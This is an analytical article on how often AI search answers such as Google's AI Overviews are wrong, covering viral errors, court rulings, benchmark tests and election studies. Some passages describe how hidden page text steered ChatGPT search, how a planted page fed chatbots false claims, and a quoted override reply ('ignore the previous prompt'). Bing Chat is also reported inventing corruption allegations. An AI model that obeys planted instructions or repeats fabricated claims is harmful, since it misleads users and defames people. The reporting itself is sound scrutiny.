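Reid also complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots". Some implied that Google had given dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy and depression, and Reid wrote that those overviews had never appeared. Google has its own records, so this may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. Reid advised people to run the searches themselves, but this works badly once Google has started making changes. When reporters from Fortune (2024) searched for pizza, cheese and glue in June, they got no overview, so Reid's test might have led them to conclude that the glue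 answer was a fake.

Fortune was following up a second problem with the glue advice. AI Overviews had begun drawing on news coverage of that advice when answering questions about glue and pizza, much as Bing had been able to retrieve articles about Sydney.

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements. According to Reid's post, it had:

- built better detection of nonsensical queries that should not get an overview
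- limited the use of satire and humour
- limited the use of forum posts and other user-written material where it could give misleading advice
- restricted overviews on kinds of query where they had not been helpful
- refined the rules for when health queries get an overview

Nearly all of these changes act before the model writes anything, either by keeping an overview from appearing or by keeping certain pages out of the prompt. That would help in the rock and glue cases but do little in the Obama case, where the source was respectable. Reid also said, without giving details, that Google had improved its algorithms to address misread pages, and that it had removed individual answers that broke its policies.

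### What "one in 7 million" counts

The post's only figure for how often things went wrong is that Google found a content-policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million "unique queries on which AI Overviews appeared". This is not an error rate, because the numerator counts policy violations rather than wrong answers, and the denominator counts each distinct query once, however often it was searched.

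The numerator counts policy violations, which the post describes as content that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative". That description doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, so AI Overviews could give the wrong closing time for a shop without adding to the count. Xu and colleagues later found that the cited pages didn't support about one claim in nine, and most such claims wouldn't violate a content policy. It isn't clear whether the glue answer counted as a violation. Common Sense Media found in 2026 that Google's published search content policies don't mention AI Overviews, which makes the rules hard to check.

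The figure also covers only violations that Google found. In the post, Google mentions monitoring feedback and outside reports, but not how much it checked for itself. If Google found only one in every hundred violations, the true rate could be as high as one in 70,000.

The denominator counts unique queries, so a query that a million people type counts once. A harmful answer to that query would add one violation to the total, even if a million people saw it. The violations could also fall on queries that only one person ever typed. The figure could be the same in both cases, so it doesn't give the chance that a user will see a harmful answer.

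The number also lost some of its conditions when other people repeated it. Search Engine Land's *Google explains how it is improving its AI Overviews* reported that "only one in every 7 million unique queries" had resulted in a violation. It left out that Google counted only queries with an overview, and only the violations Google had found.

### Commands and endearments in 2026

On 22 May 2026, three days after Google announced a more AI-centred version of its search engine, people noticed that it could no longer define the word "disregard". Google had shown dictionary definitions for years, but the AI overview now replied, "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh," according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026). "Remember", "forget", "start" and "finished" also caused trouble, and adding "definition" to the search didn't help. A search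 for "skip" produced a reply suggesting that the user's message was a test or a typo, according to TechYes' *Google ai overviews search disregard* (2026).

Google said that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries". It told MacRumors that the bug was unrelated to the announcements three days earlier (*Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google*, 2026). By the end of the day, the overview for "disregard" was gone, but those for "ignore" and "skip" were still broken.

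Reid gave a fuller explanation on a podcast in June, PPC Land reported. Google had been adding definitions for many more words in many more languages, and some of the new words could also be read as instructions. "The system thought it was a command instead of a definition," Reid said, adding that Google had since fixed the bug.

The explanation is plausible because the query and the company's instructions are in the same prompt, and the model has to infer from the wording which parts to follow. Most queries are easy to tell apart from instructions, but "ignore" on its own can be read as one. People who plant text on web pages to steer AI answers exploit the same weakness.

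This fault should have been much easier to find than Sydney's. A single word triggered it, without a long conversation or provocation, and reporters at several outlets reproduced it within hours. Reid said that medical and financial queries get extra scrutiny before launch and that this bug did little harm. Prioritizing by potential harm is reasonable when people do the testing, but if Google was adding a list of words, it could easily have run an automated check of every word for replies that weren't definitions.

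Some replies were affectionate. A user who typed "love me" got the answer "I love you!" and an offer to be a "digital confidante", according to Shopifreaks' *Google AI Overviews return garbled chatbot responses* (2026). In June a Reddit user searched for "you mean a lot to me", apparently to find out what the phrase implies, and the overview answered that the feeling was mutual.

Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, repeated that search with similar results. Other endearments got either affectionate replies or ordinary explanations, and generic phrases were more likely to get affection. Mehta then sent the same phrase to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, which replied with thanks but not affection. Gemini and Google Search run on the same underlying models, according to Reid, so the affectionate replies probably resulted from how Google had set up AI Overviews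 rather than from the model alone.

Google said in 2023 that SGE's limitations included answers that implied a persona. In mid-June 2026, Mehta reported that Google had not yet fixed the affectionate replies, and Reid later addressed only the command words.

### What viral examples can and cannot prove

A screenshot alone is weak evidence because anyone can fake one. It becomes strong evidence when other people type the same query and get the same answer, as they did with "disregard". If someone also finds the web page the answer came from, it can show why the system failed, which an average accuracy score doesn't.

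However, the number of viral examples doesn't show how common failures are. Suppose Google shows a billion overviews a day. If one in 10 million is absurd, that is 100 absurd answers a day, enough to fill a week of news stories. If one in 1,000 is absurd, that is a million a day, but newspapers would still print only the funniest dozen. The second system fails 10,000 times as often, but the coverage might look much the same. If the examples stop, Google may have fixed the problem, or people may have lost interest in it.

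Viral examples also misrepresent the kinds of error that occur. People share answers that are obviously wrong, which fool few of them. Bard's mistake about the telescope was less obvious, and it took an astrophysicist to catch it.

In July 2026, ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* reported a less obvious error. Reporters were investigating a Texas businessman when they found the website of another company he had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. The site described a global business with more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage. Google's AI Overview described the company similarly, and another overview listed it among recent winners of an industry award.

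The company is legally registered, but almost everything on its website appears to be fictional. The reporters found no trace of the executives they searched for. The phone numbers they tried were dead, and other businesses, including a baklava caterer, had listed the Texas numbers as their own. The website's code contained a leftover message from an AI website builder that costs $2.99 a month.

As in the rock case, the overview relied on a single source on an obscure subject, with nothing to contradict it. Google's 2024 fixes targeted nonsense questions, satire and forum posts, not polished corporate websites. Most readers would have had no reason to doubt the overview. The reporters doubted it because they had already spent weeks going through the owner's lawsuits and property records, and even they briefly wondered whether they had missed a major business.

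## Investigations and court cases on planted pages and false claims about people

The Brownsville website, intentionally or not, led AI Overviews to give false information. Other people have deliberately published false pages to test whether an AI search answer would repeat them, and prosecutors say one man used such an answer to support a fraud.

A test on typical queries would rarely catch cases like these because, like odd questions, they make up a small share of searches. If an overview wrongly links a small solar installer to fraud every time someone searches for its name, the product's measured error rate hardly changes, even though many of the people searching are the installer's customers.

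The evidence therefore comes from reporters' demonstrations, a criminal case and lawsuits. These can show in detail how a wrong answer harmed someone, but like viral screenshots, they don't show how often answers are wrong.

### Pages written to mislead

In December 2024, two months after OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT, the Guardian tested it on a fake website. *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show* (Evershed, 2024) describes asking ChatGPT to summarise pages containing text that the program could read but visitors could not see. One page looked like a set of camera reviews. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT first gave a normal summary of a version with no hidden text. The Guardian then added hidden instructions to rate the product positively. heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* reports that ChatGPT did so even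 though the visible reviews were negative. Hidden praise could also sway the answer without any instructions.

The control page makes this fairly convincing, because ChatGPT could summarise the reviews properly when nothing was hidden. The cause is probably the same as that of Google's "disregard" bug. However, the Guardian told ChatGPT which page to read. Someone trying to mislead the public would also need the search engine to pick that page from the whole web, which the Guardian didn't test.

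OpenAI did not comment on the test but pointed to measures already in place, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation*. It was also working on security improvements, according to the OECD incident entry *ChatGPT Search Vulnerable to Manipulation via Hidden Text* (2024).

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC technology reporter Germain (2026) describes publishing a test page on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page put Germain first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. The others were a few invented reporters and some real ones who had given permission. Less than 24 hours later, AI Overviews, the Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking when asked about the subject.

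As in the rock case, there were no other pages on the subject. Suppose a search engine passes ten pages to the model. A planted page about how vaccines work has to outrank thousands of established pages to be included, and even then the other nine will probably contradict it. But if someone asks which journalist eats the most hot dogs, the planted page may be the only one that answers the question. Google's limits on overviews for such data voids did not prevent this overview.

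The test shows that anyone can supply a chatbot's answer on a subject that few web pages cover, but it does not show that anyone can change the answer to a well-covered question. The weakness is still serious because most people and small firms have few pages about them.

Both companies' answers changed after the article came out. When Gizmodo tried the question, Google's overview replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. After further questions, Google produced an overview about a misinformation case and attributed it to "a recent study". The source was Germain's article, not a study, and the overview linked to neither the article nor the original page. ChatGPT also seemed to have dropped the claim. The companies may have fixed something, or the news coverage may have given the search engines other pages to find. If the coverage explains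 the change, a new false claim of the same kind would work just as well.

### The man who said he played for the 49ers

In August 2026 federal prosecutors charged Daejon Love, 35, and an alleged accomplice, 18, with conspiracy and wire fraud, according to KTVU's *Man accused of posing as San Francisco 49er to scam women* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Love met women through dating apps while posing as a San Francisco 49ers football player or a rich Swiss property investor, and that the accomplice posed as an investment adviser. The two allegedly took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women in four states.

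Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up. Because of his false posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player", according to a court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026). Love also posted screenshots on Instagram of an AI Overview that described him as a wide receiver for the team. The NFL and the 49ers say he never worked for either of them, according to Revolt.

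All this is the prosecution's account. Even if it is right, Love may have written the posts only for the women to see, without thinking about search engines. It is also hard to tell how much the overviews contributed. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the alleged scheme to February 2022, more than two years before Google launched AI Overviews, and Love allegedly also had doctored videos and fake bank balances to show. The court document mentions search engines alongside AI, so some of the women may have seen only ordinary links.

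The case is worrying because these women checked, as people are usually told to do. An audit that compared the overview with its sources might well have passed it too, since Love had made the same claim on his own profiles.

### How two true stories become one false one

A false claim in Google searches harmed Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota, without anyone planting a page. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. PPC Land reports that, according to the company's complaint, former customers said they had seen in Google searches that it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. The attorney general's case was against other companies, in solar finance, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

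Wolf River sold solar power in Minnesota, and the attorney general had taken action against solar companies there. The overview wrongly connected these two facts. Forrester (2026) calls this error entity conflation in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*.

Google has not explained what happened, but the way these systems work suggests a likely sequence. Someone searches for a firm's name along with a word such as "lawsuit" or "scam". The search engine finds some pages about the firm and others about lawsuits or scams in the same trade, and puts extracts from both into one prompt. An extract may have lost the heading that named the accused company. Because the model has to write an answer about the firm in the query, it is then likely to attach the accusation to that firm.

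Every page may be accurate in such a case, so better sources would not help much. But unlike the error in the 49ers answer, this kind is easy to detect by opening the links, because the page with the accusation doesn't mention the firm. Wolf River claims this is true of the pages Google cited, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*.

Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 in the state district court for Ramsey County. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) gave Google 21 days to respond. Four of the company's officers joined as plaintiffs because some overviews had named them too, and Google had the case moved to federal court. No court appears to have ruled on the merits yet, so the cancelled contracts remain Wolf River's allegation.

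In another American case, Google lost its bid in July 2026 to end a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling requires Google to defend the case but does not find it liable.

A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper (2026). Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it.

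PPC Land counted Wolf River's case as one of at least six AI defamation suits in the United States within two years. That count is a poor measure of how often AI systems defame people, because a firm has to discover the false answer before it can sue, and customers who go elsewhere don't usually explain why.

### The Munich ruling

The most detailed record of a merged identity comes from a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026). A publishing house with 12 imprints, together with one of its companies, had asked for an injunction against Google. When someone typed the publisher's name into the search box, Google's autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). On 20 January 2026, the suggested search produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It then listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers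 what to do about it.

Among other things, the two overviews linked the publisher to subscription traps, frequent changes of name, and bills for services supposedly agreed in phone calls that never took place. They cited a law firm's warning that was about a different business and did not mention the publisher. Google pointed out that real customers had complained online about the publisher's undelivered subscriptions and poor service. Those complaints, true or not, were about ordinary service problems rather than fraud, and the overviews had combined them with accusations against unconnected companies.

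The judgment also records how Google handled the complaint:

- **2 February:** The publisher's lawyers sent Google a warning letter, also by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used.
- **10 February:** The same search still produced a similar overview.
- **24 February:** Google asked for more information.

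The overviews later warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, which showed that the system could tell the two apart. Google argued that the problem had therefore gone away, but the court disagreed because Google's algorithms generate the text anew and nobody could rule out that the old claims would return.

On 28 May 2026 the court granted most of the injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The main legal question was whether the overview was Google's own statement. Under earlier German case law, a search engine that merely helps users find other people's pages has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation. LG München I held that this protection did not apply because the overview had its own wording and structure and, above all, made claims that none of the linked pages contained.

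The court gave two further reasons that seem strong. Search engines get special treatment because the web would be unusable without them, but people can use the web without AI Overviews. And if Google were not responsible, the publisher would have had nobody to sue over the merged claims, because no website had made them.

The ruling has limits. The court said Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but Google had received one and still had not compared the text with its sources. The publishers also lost on two points. The court refused to ban a claim that they worked with a particular debt collector, because the claim was not damaging in itself and they had not shown it to be false. It also refused to ban a statement that did not appear in either overview. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs.

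Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability unusual. Google said the case concerned narrow, specific errors rather than how AI Overviews work in general. The case was on appeal by mid-June, according to DLA Piper.

### A Berlin court disagrees about readers

Four days after the Munich ruling, another regional court, LG Berlin II (2026), took nearly the opposite view of what an AI search answer is. A company in a perfume group had sought an injunction for trademark infringement and unfair competition because AI Overviews and AI Mode named cheaper imitations of well-known scents, and linked to their sellers, when users asked for them.

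The court refused it. Under European trademark law, the company had to show that the search engine was using the brand names in its own commercial communication. The judges decided that the search engine was only summarising what other websites had published. They also rejected the unfair competition claim, because a search engine and a perfume seller don't compete. Like the Munich ruling, this is a first-instance decision.

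The two outcomes are compatible because the cases involved different laws and different kinds of answer. In the Berlin case, the websites really did compare the imitations with the branded perfumes, so the complaint was not about an invented link between two companies. No website had accused the Munich publisher of what the overviews described.

But the courts also disagreed about facts. LG Berlin II held that the search engine had no influence over which sources its AI used. This is hard to reconcile with Google's account that it limited satire and forum posts in overviews in 2024. The judges may have meant only that Google did not steer answers towards particular perfume sellers, and the applicant had given them no reason to believe that it did. As a general description of the system, the Munich court's view that only Google controls the algorithms is more accurate.

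The sharpest disagreement was about how readers understand overviews. According to the Berlin court, a reasonably attentive user recognises an overview as a new format for search results and does not expect the search engine to write its own content. The court said the many links make this clear, so the company doesn't need a disclaimer. It added that this would be true even if the AI did not expressly refer to the source text.

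Google had made a similar argument in Munich, adding that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. LG München I accepted that this might be true but held that it was no excuse. It compared overviews to newspaper headlines, for which German publishers can be liable even if the article corrects the impression. An overview makes sense by itself and, in the court's view, contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers ordinarily have no reason to check it. The judges also said that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and open every link.

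The Munich court therefore did not consider the label "AI Overview" enough of a warning. It did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would have been enough, though its remark about usefulness suggests some doubt. By late October 2026, Forrester had counted two German courts that treated AI answers as the platform's own speech.

Neither judgment cites a survey or an experiment on how people read these answers. The judges reasoned from the page's layout and from earlier cases. Researchers have since tested the effect of links and warnings directly. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts because of what they had read, which gives some support to the Munich view. But customers who opened the links, saw that none mentioned Wolf River and kept their contracts would have had no reason to tell anyone.

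## Tests of accuracy on short factual questions

Testers measure how often a search engine's AI answers are wrong by asking it a long list of questions. Marking is much easier when each question has one short, undisputed answer, such as a name or a year. An automated judge compares each AI answer with the correct one, and the percentage of correct answers is the system's factual accuracy on that list.

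In April 2026 The New York Times published the best-known test of this kind on AI Overviews, in an article that The Star also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi, an AI start-up, ran the test for the newspaper and found that 91% of the overviews were correct. The meaning of that figure depends heavily on the questions, which OpenAI had collected for a different purpose.

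### Questions that models got wrong

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* as a test of whether language models "know what they know". One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and another asks for the exact day Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold.

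Human annotators wrote the questions and linked each answer to a web page that supported it. They then looked at four replies to each question from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed.

OpenAI then had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the surviving questions, chosen at random. The automated judge marked 56 of these answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found:

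- 15 correct answers that the judge had marked wrong
- 13 mistakes by the annotator, such as misreading a source
- 28 faulty questions, such as one about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying

"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" estimated that about 3% of the questions in SimpleQA were faulty. The true figure may be a little higher, because annotators who consult the same mistaken page will agree, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

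*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner set of 1,000 questions that Google researchers later produced. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers removed near-duplicates and ambiguous questions, corrected some answers, and gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. For example, SimpleQA's answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, but a reply of 8,333 now counts as correct.

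Removing disputed questions and adding the ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 58.4%. To keep the test hard, the researchers then dropped questions that all the leading models they tried had answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6%. SimpleQA Verified therefore has a better answer key than SimpleQA, but its questions are no closer to what people usually type into Google.

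### What Oumi did

Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the procedure. A program searched Google for each question in an ordinary browser, disguised well enough to get past bot detection. When an overview appeared, the program expanded it, took a screenshot and converted it to text. It also collected the passages the overview cited. GPT-5 compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim.

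Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, approved of testing through the normal search page. He told Ortiz that it was also the only option, because such products don't usually offer researchers more controlled access (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026).

Oumi ran the test in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Press accounts attribute the first set of overviews to Gemini 2 and the second to Gemini 3, which fits Google's release dates. Google began sending the hardest questions to Gemini 3 in November 2025 (Engadget, *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*) and made it the default for all overviews on 27 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). "Gemini 2" is probably shorthand for Gemini 2.5, since Haas and colleagues were already testing that version in September 2025. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct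 nine out of ten times, study finds* suggests that the February overviews may have come from Flash, a less capable version of Gemini 3. That would make sense for a feature that has to answer almost at once.

According to the Times, accuracy rose from 85% in October to 91% in February. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

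### What the percentages count

Most reports of the test mention 4,326 searches, but the charts in Webb's post show that the 91% comes from 1,609 overviews. Oumi left out a question if no overview appeared after several tries or if it could not find every cited passage. The margin of error from chance is only about 1.4 percentage points either way. The excluded questions, nearly two-thirds of the set, create more uncertainty because they may have been harder or easier for Google.

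The retries could also have affected the result. Google says it shows overviews only when its systems are confident in the answer, so a missing overview may mean that the system correctly withheld an answer. By retrying, Oumi may have collected some answers that most users would not have seen.

The 37% and 56% come from a much smaller group, the 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds.

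| Result on the same 158 questions | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

These are percentages of all 158 answers, although the Times reported them as percentages of the correct ones. Among the correct answers, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to about 60%, an increase of about 30 answers, which is too many to be explained by chance. The number of wrong answers fell only from about 17 to 9, which might be chance. The overall rise from 85% to 91% is better evidence that accuracy improved if the October round was also large, but Webb does not give its size.

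An overview failed the support check if even one of its claims lacked support, whether or not that claim answered the question. An overview could give the right date for Underwood's gold album, link to a page that confirmed it, and still fail because of one unsupported remark about the album's sales. Oumi also checked claims against only the passage each link pointed to and the page's title and address, so a reader who scrolled further might find the missing support. For both reasons, the 56% overstates how often a user would be unable to verify the answer to the question.

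The accuracy grade covered only the answer to the question, so an overview that gave the right date and then added a false statement counted as correct.

Some of the mistakes resembled those of 2024. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes Ma, but answered that there was no record of an induction. It also gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened in 1986, and the Wikipedia page that Google cited gave both years.

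The Yo-Yo Ma reply is also hard to grade. SimpleQA has a third category, "not attempted", for replies that don't commit to an answer, and Haas and colleagues found that the automated judge was inconsistent in grading replies that claim information doesn't exist. Webb reports only correct and incorrect answers. "Incorrect" seems the right grade for this reply, because someone who reads that there is no record will probably conclude that Ma was never inducted.

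### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson told the Times that the study "has serious holes". Google told Ortiz that the benchmark was old and full of errors, that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, and that the questions did not reflect real searches.

SimpleQA contains errors, but if about 3% of its questions are faulty, they can explain only about a third of the 9% that Oumi marked wrong. Webb replied that Gemini models score about the same on SimpleQA and on Google's cleaned version. This is a weak defence, because Google's researchers also made the cleaned version harder after correcting it, so the similar scores don't show how much the errors lowered results on the original.

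According to Ortiz, the objection to AI grading concerns HallOumi. But HallOumi++ judged only whether sources supported the claims, while GPT-5 judged whether the answers were correct, so HallOumi's mistakes could affect the 56% figure for source support but not the 91% figure for accuracy. Webb reports that HallOumi made few mistakes in a hand check, though the check covered only 25 accurate overviews.

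A language model can fairly easily compare a reply with a known date or name. When Wei and colleagues read 300 replies that their automated judge had graded, they disagreed with only two of the grades. But in their other check, 15 of the 56 answers that the judge marked wrong were right. If GPT-5 made such mistakes equally often, they would account for another 1.5 percentage points of the measured error rate. Subtracting these and the faulty questions would leave a true error rate of about 5%, so a reasonable range for overviews on these questions is 5% to 9%.

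Google's objection that the test doesn't reflect real searches is much stronger. Few people search for the founding date of a Colombian municipality, and OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model response had answered incorrectly. Sap called the objection "somewhat valid". Overviews probably do better on common factual questions because the web has more good pages about them.

Chatbots could do worse on questions that SimpleQA leaves out. Its questions all have answers that stay the same, which excludes breaking news. In 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI overview said there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it. SimpleQA also leaves out requests for advice and for explanations of disputed subjects. The error rate on real searches could therefore be higher or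 lower than 9%.

Google's own tests have a similar limitation. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a set of Google benchmarks that includes questions reflecting the interests of many users, but the researchers kept only those that were hard for models. Google could show how often its answers are wrong by publishing an error rate for a random sample of real searches. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data.

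SimpleQA may also be easier for a search engine than Google's complaints suggest. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools such as search get nearly perfect scores on the cleaned version, and they recommend using it only to test models without search. On the original set, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported 97.1% for its V3.2-Exp model with search tools. Such a model can search several times before it answers and might find a published copy of the answer key, while an overview has to appear quickly and cheaply. Even so, 91% is not impressive for a system that can use Google's index.

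### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The Times also reported that Google was giving tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If 10% of those searches produced a wrong answer, there would be about 57 million wrong answers an hour, the figure TechSpot gave.

This calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, but many don't. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a total of up to 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 26 million an hour. With a 9% error rate, that total implies that about half of all searches produce an overview. If only 13.7% did, the rate Xu and colleagues measured, Google would show about 78 million overviews an hour, and about 7 million of them would be wrong at the same error rate.

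| Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |

The activation rate is also uncertain, since Xu and colleagues used trending queries and got overviews on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. But the error rate is the weaker part of the calculation. The 9% comes from a test of hard questions, so it is a poor estimate for overviews in general. Oumi's test cannot show whether the error rate on ordinary searches is closer to 2%, which would mean about 1.6 million wrong overviews an hour, or to 15%, which would mean nearly 12 million.

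Google handles so many searches that even a very low error rate would produce a large number of wrong answers. To tell whether overviews do harm on balance, one would need to know how many wrong answers the same people would have reached without them.

### Compared with what?

The Decoder pointed out that the Oumi study did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results. Possible comparisons include the model without search, the old results page, and a person searching alone.

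Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, reported that Gemini 3 Pro without search answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is probably the source of the Times's statement that Google's own analysis had found Gemini 3 wrong 28% of the time. The article called these results similar to Oumi's, but they measure only what the model can recall.

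Search seems to have improved accuracy more than the change of model did, but this comparison is rough, because the two tests used different questions and possibly different versions of the models. Without search, the newer model scored 18 percentage points higher than the older one. In AI Overviews, which use search, the gap was only 6 points, and even the older system scored 85%.

Google has released newer models since Oumi's second round, including Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, so the 91% applies to AI Overviews as they were in February. The research group Epoch AI tests newer models on Google's cleaned question set, but it generally follows Google's method, which excludes search. Since August 2026 it has also told models that a guess is more useful than "I don't know", according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. Without that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had declined to answer 64% of the questions,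 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Encouraging guesses makes the models' knowledge easier to compare, but a search engine should sometimes decline to answer, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current overviews work.

The closest thing to a comparison with the old results page is Google's 2024 statement that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but Google gave no figures. An outside tester could make a better comparison with little effort by checking whether the ordinary links below each overview led to the right answer. In the Hulk Hogan case, the headline below the overview was enough to correct it. In the Bob Marley case, a reader who opened the Wikipedia page would have seen both years and known to check them.

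The closest measure of human accuracy comes from SimpleQA's third annotator. The judge marked 94.4% of this person's answers correct, and the figure rises to almost 99% after allowing for the judge's mistakes and leaving out the faulty questions. Comparing this with Google's 91% is unfair to Google, because OpenAI had selected questions that people could answer and models found difficult. It had removed questions on which two annotators disagreed and kept only those that at least one model response had got wrong. An annotator whose job is to find the answer may also search more patiently than someone looking up a fact on a phone.

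A fairer experiment would give ordinary users the same questions, show an overview to a random half of the users and only links to the rest, and record what they believed at the end and how long they took. Neither OpenAI nor Oumi did this, so the 91% doesn't show whether overviews leave people better or worse informed than links alone. That depends on how many people would otherwise have given up or trusted a bad page, and how many would have opened a good page and read the right answer there.

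## Journalists' tests on news and elections

Journalists and election researchers have tested chatbots on changing news and disputed subjects, which SimpleQA leaves out. People who know the material graded the replies. Failure rates in these tests ranged from 31% to more than 60%, whereas Oumi found 9% of AI Overviews wrong. Most of that gap seems to come from differences in what the testers asked and what they counted as a failure.

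### Bing Chat and three elections

In October 2023 Switzerland held a federal election, and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse elected new parliaments. AlgorithmWatch, a human rights group, and AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, tested Bing Chat on all three elections. *Generative AI and elections* (2023) describes their tests.

Political scientists and local journalists helped write questions that voters might type, such as how to vote, who was standing and what the polls showed. The team prepared 3,515 questions but could ask only 867 because Bing's checks for automated visitors kept interrupting. It asked some of these questions repeatedly, collected 5,759 replies and graded 1,374 of the replies.

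| Language | Replies graded | Accurate | Evasive | With a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% |

The "evasive" category includes refusals, replies to a different question, and replies with a warning that the information might be incomplete or out of date. A correct poll figure with a sensible caveat would therefore count as evasive.

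Bing Chat made fewer errors in French than in German only because it evaded more of the French questions. Among replies that were not evasive, 56% were wrong in French, 57% in German and 28% in English. The comparison is rough, since all the French questions were about Switzerland.

Many of the errors were out-of-date facts. Bing Chat often named Volker Bouffier, who had retired from politics more than a year earlier, as the conservatives' lead candidate in Hesse. It also got polls wrong. AlgorithmWatch reported that on 12 September the chatbot put the Freie Wähler party in Bavaria at 4%, when forecasts that day ranged from 12% to 17%.

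The worst replies contained invented scandals. When the researchers asked why a particular candidate faced corruption allegations, Bing Chat usually made some up, and the allegations were different each time. This is a hard test because the question presupposes that the allegations exist, but voters who have heard a rumour do ask questions like that.

Asking the same question repeatedly showed that missing information was not the main cause of the errors. Bing Chat named outdated candidates in Hesse on 21 August, the right ones three days later and outdated ones again the following week. Repetition also makes the overall error rate of 31% harder to interpret. One question about the Swiss candidates accounts for 89 of the 1,374 replies, so the rate describes this collection, not a typical voter's chance of getting a wrong answer. *A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers* makes the collection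 public, so other researchers can regrade the replies.

### Microsoft's response

AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six of the questions in early October. Microsoft replied that it had corrected some of the answers and made Bing Chat more accurate in general. It also recommended the "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, although "Balanced", which the researchers had used, was still the default.

The researchers then asked the questions again. Bing Chat gave correct polls for Bavaria and a correct account of a scandal about an antisemitic leaflet. It had previously recommended extremist channels on the messaging service Telegram. This time it declined to recommend any, replying in English to a question in German. It still gave wrong lists of Swiss candidates, and it invented a corruption story in two of three attempts. One of the sources it cited was AlgorithmWatch's press release about Bing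 Chat's errors.

The retest was small and about half of the answers improved, so AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' conclusion that Microsoft was "unable or unwilling to fix the problem" is too strong. Microsoft seems instead to have fixed individual topics, sometimes by blocking answers about them.

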